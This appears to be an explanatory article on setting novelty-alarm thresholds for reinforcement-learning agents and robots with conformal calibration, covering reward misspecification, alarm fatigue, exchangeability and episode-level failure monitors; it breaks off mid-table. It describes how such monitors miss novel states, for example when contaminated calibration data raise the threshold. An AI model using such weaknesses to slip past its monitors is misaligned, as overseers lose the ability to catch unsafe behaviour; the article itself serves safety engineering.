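# Conformal novelty thresholds for agents whose own policy changes their data

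## What is a novelty threshold, and why would an agent need one?

A novelty threshold is a cut-off on a score that measures how unfamiliar a situation is. An agent, meaning a robot or program that acts on its surroundings, computes this score as it runs. When the score rises above the cut-off, the agent raises an alarm and stops, calls a person or acts more cautiously. Engineers want such alarms because a system trained under one range of conditions can behave badly outside that range, often with no outward sign of trouble.

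Choosing the cut-off is difficult because one that is too low causes constant false alarms, and one that is too high misses real emergencies. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past data, by ranking each new score among old ones, and guarantees how often false alarms will occur. The guarantee holds only if past and future data are alike in a precise sense, and an agent can break that condition by changing its own behaviour.

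### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, describes behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which for a delivery robot might consist of its position, its speed and whatever is in front of it. The agent takes an action, such as turning left, and the world moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may be random. An episode is one complete run, such as leaving the charger and coming back to it.

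A reward function assigns a number to each state, and training pushes the agent towards a policy that collects a large total over an episode. The reward is a given in the mathematics, but in practice a person writes it, and the reward they write (the designed reward) can differ from the one they had in mind.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with a robot that has to cross open ground to a target. Its designer, Alice, expects lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to tell them apart, then writes a reward that favours quick progress and discourages driving on grass. The robot then meets lava. Because the perception system was never trained on lava, its classification is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary, so the robot may drive straight in.

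No amount of testing on lawns could have exposed this fault, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to identical driving where there is no lava. Alice's good results are therefore evidence only about grass and dirt.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as a clue to what she wants, and interpret it in light of the conditions she tested. The robot considers the various rewards that would have produced similar behaviour in her tests and plans for the worst of them. In their simulations, the training maps held no lava and the test maps held 5%, and the robot learned to avoid lava although nobody had penalised it. The method did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every patch of ground into one of the known terrain types. The robot then had to infer the possible rewards from driving planned on those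 labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be. The researchers acknowledge that the robot will avoid whatever the tests left open, even something good such as a pot of gold.

A novelty alarm applies the same idea more crudely. It compares the present state with the states in which somebody checked the reward, and treats the reward as unreliable when they differ too much, without trying to infer what the designer wanted. It can flag harmless states because they are unfamiliar and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. Novelty is a proxy for the reward being untested in a state, and it is only as good as the comparison used to measure it.

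### What the agent does with an alarm

When an agent detects something novel, the simplest response is to stop. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) recommend this where continuing could be dangerous, such as for robots near people or programs that handle money. They leave it to an operator to work out how to retrain the agent.

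Asking for help makes more sense where a person is already on hand. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons. Their agent measures how far its current state is from the states it has met before, and asks a mentor what to do when that distance is large. They assume that knowledge carries over between similar states, less reliably as the similarity falls. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero. The result matters most where mistakes are permanent, because the agent never has to try a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous.

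The agent can also hand control to a policy that people already trust. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose model of the world allows for a very large loss. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untried scheme and, by its own model, a great deal to lose. When its predicted total reward, suitably averaged, falls to −1 or below, a mentor policy takes over until the prediction recovers. Ebtekar and Cohen treat novelty as a warning of two dangers, a hazardous environment and a reward that no longer matches its designer's intentions. The handover depends on predicted reward, with no separate novelty score, but someone still has to choose the fixed threshold.

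### Scores, false alarms and misses

A novelty score is a number that is larger the less a situation resembles the reference data, meaning the stock of situations that count as familiar. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, test eight ways of computing one. The plainest measures how far a state x lies from the average familiar state μ, allowing for the ordinary variation among familiar states:

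(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Another method trains a model to predict the next state and uses the size of its error as the score. Another trains several models and measures how much their predictions disagree. None of these scores is a probability. A score of 7 indicates a more unusual state than a score of 5, but judging how unusual either state is requires knowing what scores familiar states usually get.

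*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes an agent that reaches states it seldom met in training from an agent whose environment has changed, so that the same action now has a different effect. Zollicoffer and colleagues encountered the first case with a simulated agent that always crossed a room from left to right and so never had a reason to look at the back of a door. When they started it on the far side, their detector flagged the back of the door as novel, although the door had not changed. Detection became far more accurate once they trained the agent from both sides. They leave open whether the first alarm was a mistake. For an alarm meant to protect a designed reward, it is natural to call a situation familiar if it is of a kind in which the designer checked the reward, however rarely the agent encounters it.

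A novelty threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm on a situation that is actually familiar, and the false-alarm rate is the long-run frequency or probability of false alarms. A miss is a novel situation that raises no alarm. For any given score, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

No choice of threshold can prevent some misses. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots and tried several kinds of detector on each. At one strength of corruption, the one-legged robot fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector had fired. At every strength, the detectors missed corruption that oscillated around zero, apparently because it left no trace in the prediction errors used to compute the scores.

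### What false alarms cost

False alarms can stop a machine unnecessarily. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot arm working near a vase, controlled by UNISafe, a method that treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared when conditions changed, but it flagged states as unfamiliar so often that the backup safety policy kept intervening, until the robot stalled and left many of its tasks unfinished.

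When a person answers the alarms, false alarms can weaken their response to real ones. The best-documented case is intensive care, where up to 85% of alarms are false, mainly because threshold limits do not fit the patient's condition, according to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*. In one survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* also reports delayed responses and staff turning down the volume or disabling alarms.

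The effect is not universal. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft were on course to come too close. About 47% of the warnings were false, yet controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no slower to act on the true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the warning came, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and did not depend on the alert. A person supervising a fleet of robots from another room has much less information, so their situation seems closer to the nurse's than to the controller's.

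### Why a hand-picked threshold is not enough

Designers often set the alarm to sound when a score is more than three standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a familiar situation will set off the alarm about once in 740 times. Scores need not follow a bell curve, and Hong found a much heavier tail of large errors in one of his robots than in the others. When the shape of the distribution is unknown, the best general upper bound on the false alarm rate (Cantelli's inequality) is one in ten, and even that assumes the designer knows the true average and standard deviation rather than estimates from a sample.

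False-alarm rates can be even higher in practice. On one of Hong's robots, a two-legged walker, they ranged from 12% to 44%, depending on the detectors' settings, with almost no sensor corruption. Good settings also didn't carry over between environments. Within each environment, a simple formula based on the detector's settings predicted fairly well how much corruption it took to trigger an alarm, but a single formula for all four environments accounted for only 45% of the variation.

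Zollicoffer and colleagues found the same weakness in an established detector, even though they tuned its settings separately for each environment. It raised false alarms at rates between 17% and 43% on four Atari games, and as high as 68% on a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. They also argue that setting a threshold by hand requires some idea of the anomalies to come, which a designer doesn't have for an unforeseen hazard like lava. Their own detector compares two quantities inside the agent's predictive model and has no threshold to tune. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment they tried. This strong result shows that a good score can make the choice of threshold much less important. However, the rate was measured on particular tasks with particular trained policies, so it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms elsewhere.

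### Calibration data and exchangeability

To get such a limit, the designer can set the threshold from calibration data, which are familiar examples kept apart from those used to train the score. A model usually fits its own training examples better than other familiar examples, so their scores run low and a threshold based on them would be too strict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, fit their detector on one set of clean episodes and set the alarm level on another.

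Calibration data are useful only if they resemble what comes later. The form of resemblance that conformal methods need is exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the condition as

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ.

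Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, explain exchangeability with tiles in a bag. Joe makes five observations, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands it to Bill, who finds a 3, two 4s and two 7s. If the observations are exchangeable, all 30 distinct orders of these values are equally likely, and the chance that the last observation was a 4 is 2 in 5, because two of the five tiles are 4s. If Joe had been reading a thermometer in a steadily warming room, the observations would not be exchangeable, and Bill would be right to bet that the last reading was a 7.

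Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands heads 10% of the time, and someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second much more likely, because the coin was probably the one that favors heads. But heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09, so the order carries no information.

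If a new situation's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any rank among them. A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability because, as Mittag and colleagues point out, each action helps determine the next state and so the data the detector will see.

### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries goods around a warehouse with two zones, the aisles between the shelves (zone A) and the loading dock (zone B). Its designer tested the reward in both zones, so both are familiar, and any alarm in either is a false alarm.

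The robot's novelty score tends to be higher at the dock, where lorries, pallets and people keep changing the scene. At a random moment, the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in zone A, and anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 in zone B.

The calibration data come from a policy that keeps the robot in the aisles 90% of the time. The robot later switches to a new policy, perhaps because further training led it to do more dock work, and splits its time equally between the zones.

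| | Zone A (aisles) | Zone B (loading dock) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the designer test the reward here? | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty scores | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Share of time, calibration policy | 90% | 10% |
| Share of time, later policy | 50% | 50% |

Everything else stays the same, including the building, the reward, how the robot computes its score, and the spread of scores within each zone.

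## How does conformal calibration guarantee a false-alarm rate?

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot will accept an alarm on at most 5% of familiar moments. The designer doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed, because conformal calibration uses only their order from lowest to highest.

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the general framework in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) used it to detect anomalies in data from ships, in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), in 2015 they published the version described here, which splits the data in two.

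### From a score to a p-value

The designer starts with a set of familiar situations and an alarm level α, the highest false-alarm rate they will accept. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the familiar data at random into a training part and a calibration part of n points.
2. Train the novelty score on the training part only, then freeze it.
3. Compute the scores of the n calibration points.
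4. When a new situation arrives, compute its score S and the conformal p-value, p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (n + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.05, a new score has a p-value of 0.31 if 30 calibration scores equal or exceed it, and the robot carries on. The alarm sounds only if at most four calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, so the new score must exceed the fifth-largest calibration score.

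The 1 in the formula counts the new situation as a member of its own comparison group. Leaving it out breaks the guarantee. With 100 calibration points and a 5% target, the alarm would sound whenever five or fewer of those points scored at least as high as the new situation, which happens to a familiar situation 6 times in 101, or 5.9% of the time.

The scoring function also needs to be frozen. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, present nonconform, a package that applies these steps to existing anomaly detectors. They warn that several detectors in a widely used library are incompatible with the method because they have no fixed scoring function after training. A novelty score that keeps learning while the robot works has the same problem.

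### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a new situation is actually familiar, and assume for now that its score and the n calibration scores are all different. Let R be the rank of the new score among these n + 1 scores, counted from the top, so that R = 1 if it is the highest. The p-value is R / (n + 1).

The next step is the one that uses exchangeability. If the new situation is exchangeable with the calibration data, every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take each rank:

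P(R = r) = 1 / (n + 1) for r = 1, …, n + 1.

The rest is counting. The alarm sounds when R is at most α(n + 1), and the number of ranks that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down. Therefore

P(false alarm) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.05, five of the 100 possible ranks trigger the alarm, so the false-alarm probability is exactly 5%. Ties between scores can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer. Without ties, the probability is at most 1/(n + 1) below α, so the method is barely stricter than necessary when n is large.

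The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, the number of features or the quality of the score. If the situations are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same frozen function produced all of them. The counting is valid for any exchangeable scores, so a false-alarm rate above α means the situations were not exchangeable or the scoring rule changed.

### How many calibration points an alarm needs

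The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is its value when the new score beats every calibration score. An alarm is therefore possible only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Conformal calibration needs at least 19 calibration points for a 5% alarm level, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer points, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but only because the alarm never sounds, even when the robot is in danger.

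An agent that checks itself often needs many calibration points to keep false alarms rare. A robot that checks once a second makes 28,800 checks in an eight-hour shift, so a 5% alarm level would give about 1,440 false alarms. To expect only one per shift, the designer needs an alarm level of 1 in 28,800, which requires at least 28,799 calibration points.

A random draw can remove this floor. The smoothed version of the p-value places the new score at random within its step of 1/(n + 1). With nine calibration points and α = 0.05, a new score that is more extreme than all nine gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.1, so the alarm sounds half the time. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 5%, but whether an extreme situation triggers the alarm depends on chance. Deng and Fu (2026) prove in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that this randomisation keeps the guarantee, but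 conclude that it doesn't generally substitute for more calibration data. Hennhöfer and colleagues also offer an option that fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and can return arbitrarily small p-values, but it lacks the finite-sample guarantee that was the reason for using conformal calibration.

### One calibration set, used many times

The 5% in the proof is an average over random draws of both the new situation and the calibration set. But a designer usually draws one calibration set and relies on it for months. Statisticians call the averaged guarantee "marginal" and a guarantee for one particular calibration set "calibration-conditional".

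The difference is easy to calculate if all the familiar situations are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. For each calibration score, consider the probability that a new familiar situation would score higher. These 99 probabilities behave like 99 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the fifth-largest score, so the false-alarm rate it produces is the fifth-smallest of these numbers. That quantity follows a known distribution, Beta(5, 95), with mean 0.05 and standard deviation

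√(0.05 × 0.95 / 101) ≈ 0.022.

A little under half of calibration sets therefore produce a false-alarm rate above 5%. About one in ten produces a rate above 8%, and about one in forty a rate above 10%. The designer cannot tell from the calibration scores alone whether their set is one of these.

More calibration data narrows the spread of the real false-alarm rate, but slowly. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), the spread relative to α shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration points, so low alarm levels need far more points. With 1,600 points, a 10% alarm level is very unlikely to produce a real rate above 12%, but a 1% level can still produce a rate of 1.5%. This calculation requires independent draws, while the averaged guarantee needs only exchangeability, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal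 Prediction* explains.

A designer who wants assurance about a particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. For a single alarm level, the designer can calculate how strict it must be from the Beta distribution. With 99 points, moving the threshold from the fifth-largest to the second-largest calibration score keeps the real false-alarm rate at or below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, compared with 88% for the third-largest. Using the second-largest score lowers the average false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% but causes more misses.

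Bates and colleagues correct the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every alarm level at once. They look for numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, when n random numbers between 0 and 1 are sorted, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the smallest is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n. They then replace an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the corrected p-values are valid at every level, so the designer can try several thresholds and still trust the result.

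With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, this correction turns a p-value of 0.025 into about 0.038. In one version of the method, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The correction is severe for small calibration sets. With 100 points and a 5% alarm level, the alarm in that same version would sound only when the new score exceeds all 100 calibration scores.

### Many alarms at once

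Controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that most alarms are real. If a robot meets 990 familiar states and 10 novel ones, a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 50 false alarms. Even if the robot catches all 10 novel states, about five in six alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, so it measures this problem directly.

The standard way to limit the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given m p-values, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k situations with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most α.

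Conformal p-values are correlated because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores run low, every new situation looks more unusual than it should, and all the p-values shrink together. With n calibration points, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), or about 1% for 99 points, but the effect accumulates over many tests. Bates and colleagues demonstrate this with Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains anything novel. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%.

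The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence. The p-values of familiar situations tend to rise and fall together, and statisticians had already proved that the procedure tolerates this kind of dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have the required property when the familiar situations are independent, so the false discovery rate stays at or below α on average. However, the smallest possible p-value limits what the procedure can flag. With 999 calibration points, 1,000 situations to test and a 10% target, a formula of Deng and Fu implies that the procedure must flag at least ten situations or none.

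This average is also taken over calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues ran a simulation to test how much that matters. They gave each of 100 simulated practitioners 1,000 points to train a detector, 1,000 to calibrate it, and 100 test sets of 1,000 points, a tenth of them outliers. The target false discovery rate was 10%. Ordinary conformal p-values met the target on average over the practitioners, but many practitioners with unlucky calibration sets consistently exceeded it across their test sets. The corrected p-values kept at least 90% of practitioners at or below the target.

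On real data, the correction sometimes reduced detection power slightly and sometimes severely. The table gives results from Bates and colleagues for a target of 20%. The columns headed "unlucky" give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate, which one in ten data splits exceeded.

| Data set | Unlucky, ordinary | Unlucky, corrected | Outliers detected, ordinary | Outliers detected, corrected |
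|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The correction needed for the stronger guarantee removed almost no detections when the score separated outliers well, as on the shuttle data, but it removed most of them when the score separated outliers poorly.

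Even with a well-behaved calibration set, the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be well above its expected value. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the actual share. For familiar situations, the joint distribution of the p-values depends only on the number of calibration and test points, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. They use the simulations to derive an upper limit on the share of false alarms that holds at all thresholds simultaneously, with a chosen probability, say 90%, so an operator can look at the alarms before choosing a threshold.

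These batch methods suit a person reviewing a day's log better than a robot that must decide immediately, because Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can flag any of them. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for data arriving one at a time are more conservative, since each decision is made without the later p-values.

### Detection, and validity in each kind of state

The proof covers only familiar situations and gives no minimum detection rate for novel ones. A score that is pure random noise meets the guarantee as well as a good one does, and it raises the alarm on 5% of familiar states and 5% of lava. Bates and colleagues report a real example on an image data set called ALOI, where conformal detection with a standard anomaly score kept false discoveries far below the target but found practically none of the outliers. Calibration sets the false-alarm rate of whatever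 score the designer supplies, so the score itself has to distinguish lava from grass.

The guarantee applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all states, so the rate in one kind of state can be much higher. In the warehouse, with a very large calibration set, the threshold for a 5% alarm level is 1.0. Scores in the aisles never exceed 1.0, so the false-alarm rate there is zero. Half the scores at the loading dock exceed it, so the rate there is 50%, which would make the alarm useless to a person who works at the dock. The robot spends 10% of its time at the dock, so the average rate is 5%, as guaranteed.

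Calibrating each zone on its own data gives a separate 5% guarantee in each, but it requires more data. Of 99 calibration points, only about ten would come from the dock, and an alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that when states vary continuously instead of falling into a few groups, no method can guarantee the rate at every exact state without further assumptions.

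*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses observations that are ordinary overall but strange in context, such as a number of bicycle rentals that would be normal at 8:00 but odd at another hour. A localised p-value gives more weight to calibration points whose context resembles the new one. This lowers the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would carry as much information, and with little calibration data a localised p-value can do worse than the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues recover some of the loss by also using the new, unlabelled data to estimate what is normal in each context. Weights have other uses, such as adjusting for a changed mix of situations, which nonconform also supports.

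### Novel situations hidden in the calibration data

So far the calibration data have contained only familiar situations, but in practice they may include a few novel ones, because nobody has checked every record. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes false alarms rarer. A decent score gives the novel situations high values, which raise the threshold.

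Suppose 4 of the robot's 99 calibration points are unnoticed lava states, and lava always scores higher than familiar ground. The fifth-largest calibration score is then the highest familiar one, and the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1 in 96. With a fifth lava state in the set, the threshold is a lava score, and the robot will miss one new lava state in six. With ten, it will miss more than half. For a safety alarm, misses are worse than false alarms, and the false-alarm rate does not reveal them.

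Contamination can also raise the false-alarm rate if the outliers in the calibration set tend to score lower than familiar situations. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon because it requires a poor detector or outliers designed to deceive one. On six image data sets, with an alarm level of 1%, they found that contamination of 1%, 3% and 5% lowered the actual false-alarm rate to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. With a clean calibration set, the detector would have found almost twice as many outliers as it did at 5% contamination.

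Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking them is unsafe, because some belong to familiar situations that merely look odd. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers, the false-alarm rate at 5% contamination rose to 3.6%, more than three times the intended 1%. In their own method, a person inspects the 50 highest-scoring calibration points and removes only the real outliers. This kept the rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost detections. Using the same 50 labels to build a small, clean calibration set gave no detections, because a 1% alarm level needs at least 99 calibration points. These results apply to a calibration set that stays fixed after cleaning. A set that keeps admitting new data as the agent runs can go wrong in other ways.

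## Should the threshold be calibrated on single states or on whole episodes?

A robot's successive states depend on each other. If the warehouse robot is at the loading dock now, it will almost certainly be there a second later, and its novelty scores will stay high until it leaves. This complicates calibration even when the policy and the building don't change.

Suppose the designer records ten episodes of 100 steps each and pools the states into a calibration set of 1,000 points. States from one episode resemble each other more than they resemble states from the robot's next episode, so a new state is not exchangeable with the pooled ones, and the designer has closer to ten observations than 1,000. If the robot never visited the dock during those ten episodes, the set contains no dock scores.

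Picking one random state from each episode solves this problem, provided that episodes do not influence one another. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use similar data in *Predictive Red Teaming*. Their anomaly detector forecasts how well a robot arm will cope with changes such as a higher table, using only the camera images from the start of each episode. They set its threshold so that it flags ordinary images at the policy's usual failure rate, which is useful for forecasting but does not limit false alarms.

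Even if the false-alarm rate is correctly 5% per state, an operator can infer little from it about how often alarms will interrupt the robot. If the steps of a 100-step episode were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, of familiar episodes would contain at least one false alarm. With dependent steps, that share can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

In the warehouse, the same 5% false alarm rate per state can produce very different rates per episode. With the threshold at 1.0, half of the steps at the dock raise an alarm and none of the steps in the aisles do. If the robot spends one whole episode in ten at the dock, about 10% of episodes contain a false alarm. If it instead spends ten steps of every episode there, and scores vary independently from step to step, 99.9% of episodes contain one.

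### Taking the highest score of each episode

An operator who cares about interruptions can ask for a different guarantee, that at most 5% of familiar episodes contain any alarm. To get it, the designer reduces each of N calibration episodes to a single number, its highest novelty score:

Mᵢ = the largest score in episode i.

The threshold λ is then the k-th smallest of these N maxima, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

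The proof is the earlier ranking argument, with episodes in place of states. An alarm sounds at some point in a new episode exactly when its maximum exceeds λ, which only the top N + 1 − k of the N + 1 possible ranks allow. If the episodes are exchangeable, so are their maxima, and therefore

P(any alarm in a familiar episode) ≤ (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

States within an episode can depend on each other, because the argument doesn't involve comparing two states from the same episode. Episodes can also differ in length, as long as new episodes vary in length the way the old ones did.

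With 19 episodes and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The maximum of a new familiar episode exceeds this threshold with probability 1 in 20. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this rule on four practice tasks for a surgical robot, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. The score measures how badly a new camera image fits a learned model's predictions, given the preceding images and the robot's commands. The researchers set the threshold for each task from 19 successful episodes, then tested the monitor on 80 more successes and 320 failures across the four tasks.

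With a camera on the robot's wrist, the alarm sounded in 2 of the 80 successful episodes (2.5%) and caught 95.6% of the failures, on average about a second after the failure began. It caught 98.7% of induced failures but only 87.8% of natural ones. With a fixed camera, the same procedure gave no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures, because the score separated successful and failed episodes poorly. Across four training runs with different random starting points, the wrist camera's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and its detection rate 93.4%.

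Calibrating on whole episodes gives a stronger guarantee but uses up data quickly. Nineteen episodes of 100 steps contain 1,900 states but count as 19 calibration points. If the episodes are independent, about one in seven such calibration sets gives an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

The threshold also rises. Suppose every warehouse episode includes ten steps at the dock, again with independent scores. With many calibration episodes, the threshold moves from 1.0 to about 1.49, close to the highest score the dock can produce. A patch of lava that scores 1.3 would have raised an alarm under the old threshold but not under the new one.

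### Which episodes count as familiar

In experiments with learned robot policies, the familiar class is usually "successful episodes of this policy", so a false alarm is an alarm during an episode in which the robot completes its task. This definition is convenient because a person can label an episode by looking at its end.

If the threshold is meant to protect a designed reward, the calibration episodes need to be ones in which somebody checked the reward along the whole route, rather than ones chosen because the task succeeded. A robot can complete its task after passing through a situation its designer never considered, and it can fail in familiar surroundings because of a clumsy grasp. Checking the whole route takes more work than checking the outcome.

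A change in conditions can make an episode novel without making it fail. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calibrated their monitor, FAIL-Detect, on ordinary successes of a two-armed robot folding a towel. They then started the robot with a crumpled towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. The robot still succeeded in over half of its attempts, but under changes of this kind some of the scores flagged nearly every successful episode. These are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect failure, but most are correct if it is meant to detect novelty.

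Xu and colleagues also noticed that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. Calibrating on successes from the changed setting generally helped, but the robot must first succeed there several times, so this method can't protect against a hazard that nobody has foreseen.

It also matters that the calibration episodes come from the policy itself. Huang and colleagues compared the human demonstrations they had used for training with the policy's own successes. The median episode maximum was 2.2% to 8.4% lower for the policy, so a threshold taken from the demonstrations would have been somewhat too high and caused extra misses.

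### Thresholds that vary during the episode

A single threshold must sit above the highest score in a normal episode, which makes it too high for the parts where scores are normally low. The problem is worst for scores that accumulate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called STAC, for policies that propose a short sequence of actions at each decision. Each sequence overlaps in time with the one before it. STAC measures how much the proposals for the shared period have changed and adds up these changes over the episode, so a policy that keeps switching between plans builds up a large total.

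The total never falls because no change can be negative, so its final value is its maximum. Agia therefore sets the threshold from the final totals of successful episodes and proves that it limits the chance of a false alarm at any point during an episode. Detection can be slow, however. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues found that STAC took 352 steps on average to detect a failure, while a successful episode lasted only 151.

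A time-varying band lets the threshold follow the normal course of the score. Xu and colleagues build theirs from successful episodes in four steps.

1. Split the episodes into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μ(t) at each step t, and a width s(t) that can be larger where normal episodes vary more.
3. For each episode in the second group, find its largest excess over the average, measured in widths: the maximum over t of (score at t − μ(t)) / s(t).
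4. Let h be the conformal cut-off for these maxima, and raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

This is episode-maximum calibration applied to a rescaled score. The rescaling depends only on the first group, so the episode maxima in the second group and the maximum of a new successful episode remain exchangeable, and the same proof applies.

If the warehouse robot always spends 90 steps in the aisles and then ten at the dock, a band of constant width puts the threshold near 1.0 in the aisles and 1.5 at the dock. Lava that scores 1.3 in an aisle now sets off the alarm. But if the robot visits the dock at a different time in each episode, the average score is nearly the same at every step and the band helps little.

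Xu and colleagues fitted a band to STAC in eight simulated settings. Detection became faster in all eight, and on the peg task the detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. Their weighted measure of accuracy improved in five settings and worsened in three. Huang and colleagues also tried bands. With the wrist camera, the bands removed both false alarms but lowered the detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%.

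Splitting the data makes a shortage of episodes worse. In the real-robot experiments of Xu and colleagues, the split left between 12 and 23 episodes for setting the height of the band. With 12, the proof can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Huang and colleagues took the shape of their bands from the human demonstrations, so they could use the successful policy episodes to set the height.

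### How the guarantees held up in experiments

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of thresholds. Its monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for how scattered the policy's possible actions are. Each score is a sum over the most recent steps, so neighbouring values share much of their data, but this overlap does not affect a guarantee for whole episodes.

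They tried a constant threshold calculated from episode maxima, a time-varying band, and a simpler rule that takes a separate quantile of the calibration scores at every step. The simpler rule limits false alarms at each step but gives no guarantee for the whole episode. The table compares their results, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks, with those for STAC and the surgical robot.

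| Monitor and threshold | Calibration episodes per task | Target false-alarm rate | Successful episodes with an alarm | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, simulated box closing | 50 | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| STAC, simulated object covering | 50 | 5% | 7% | 12% |
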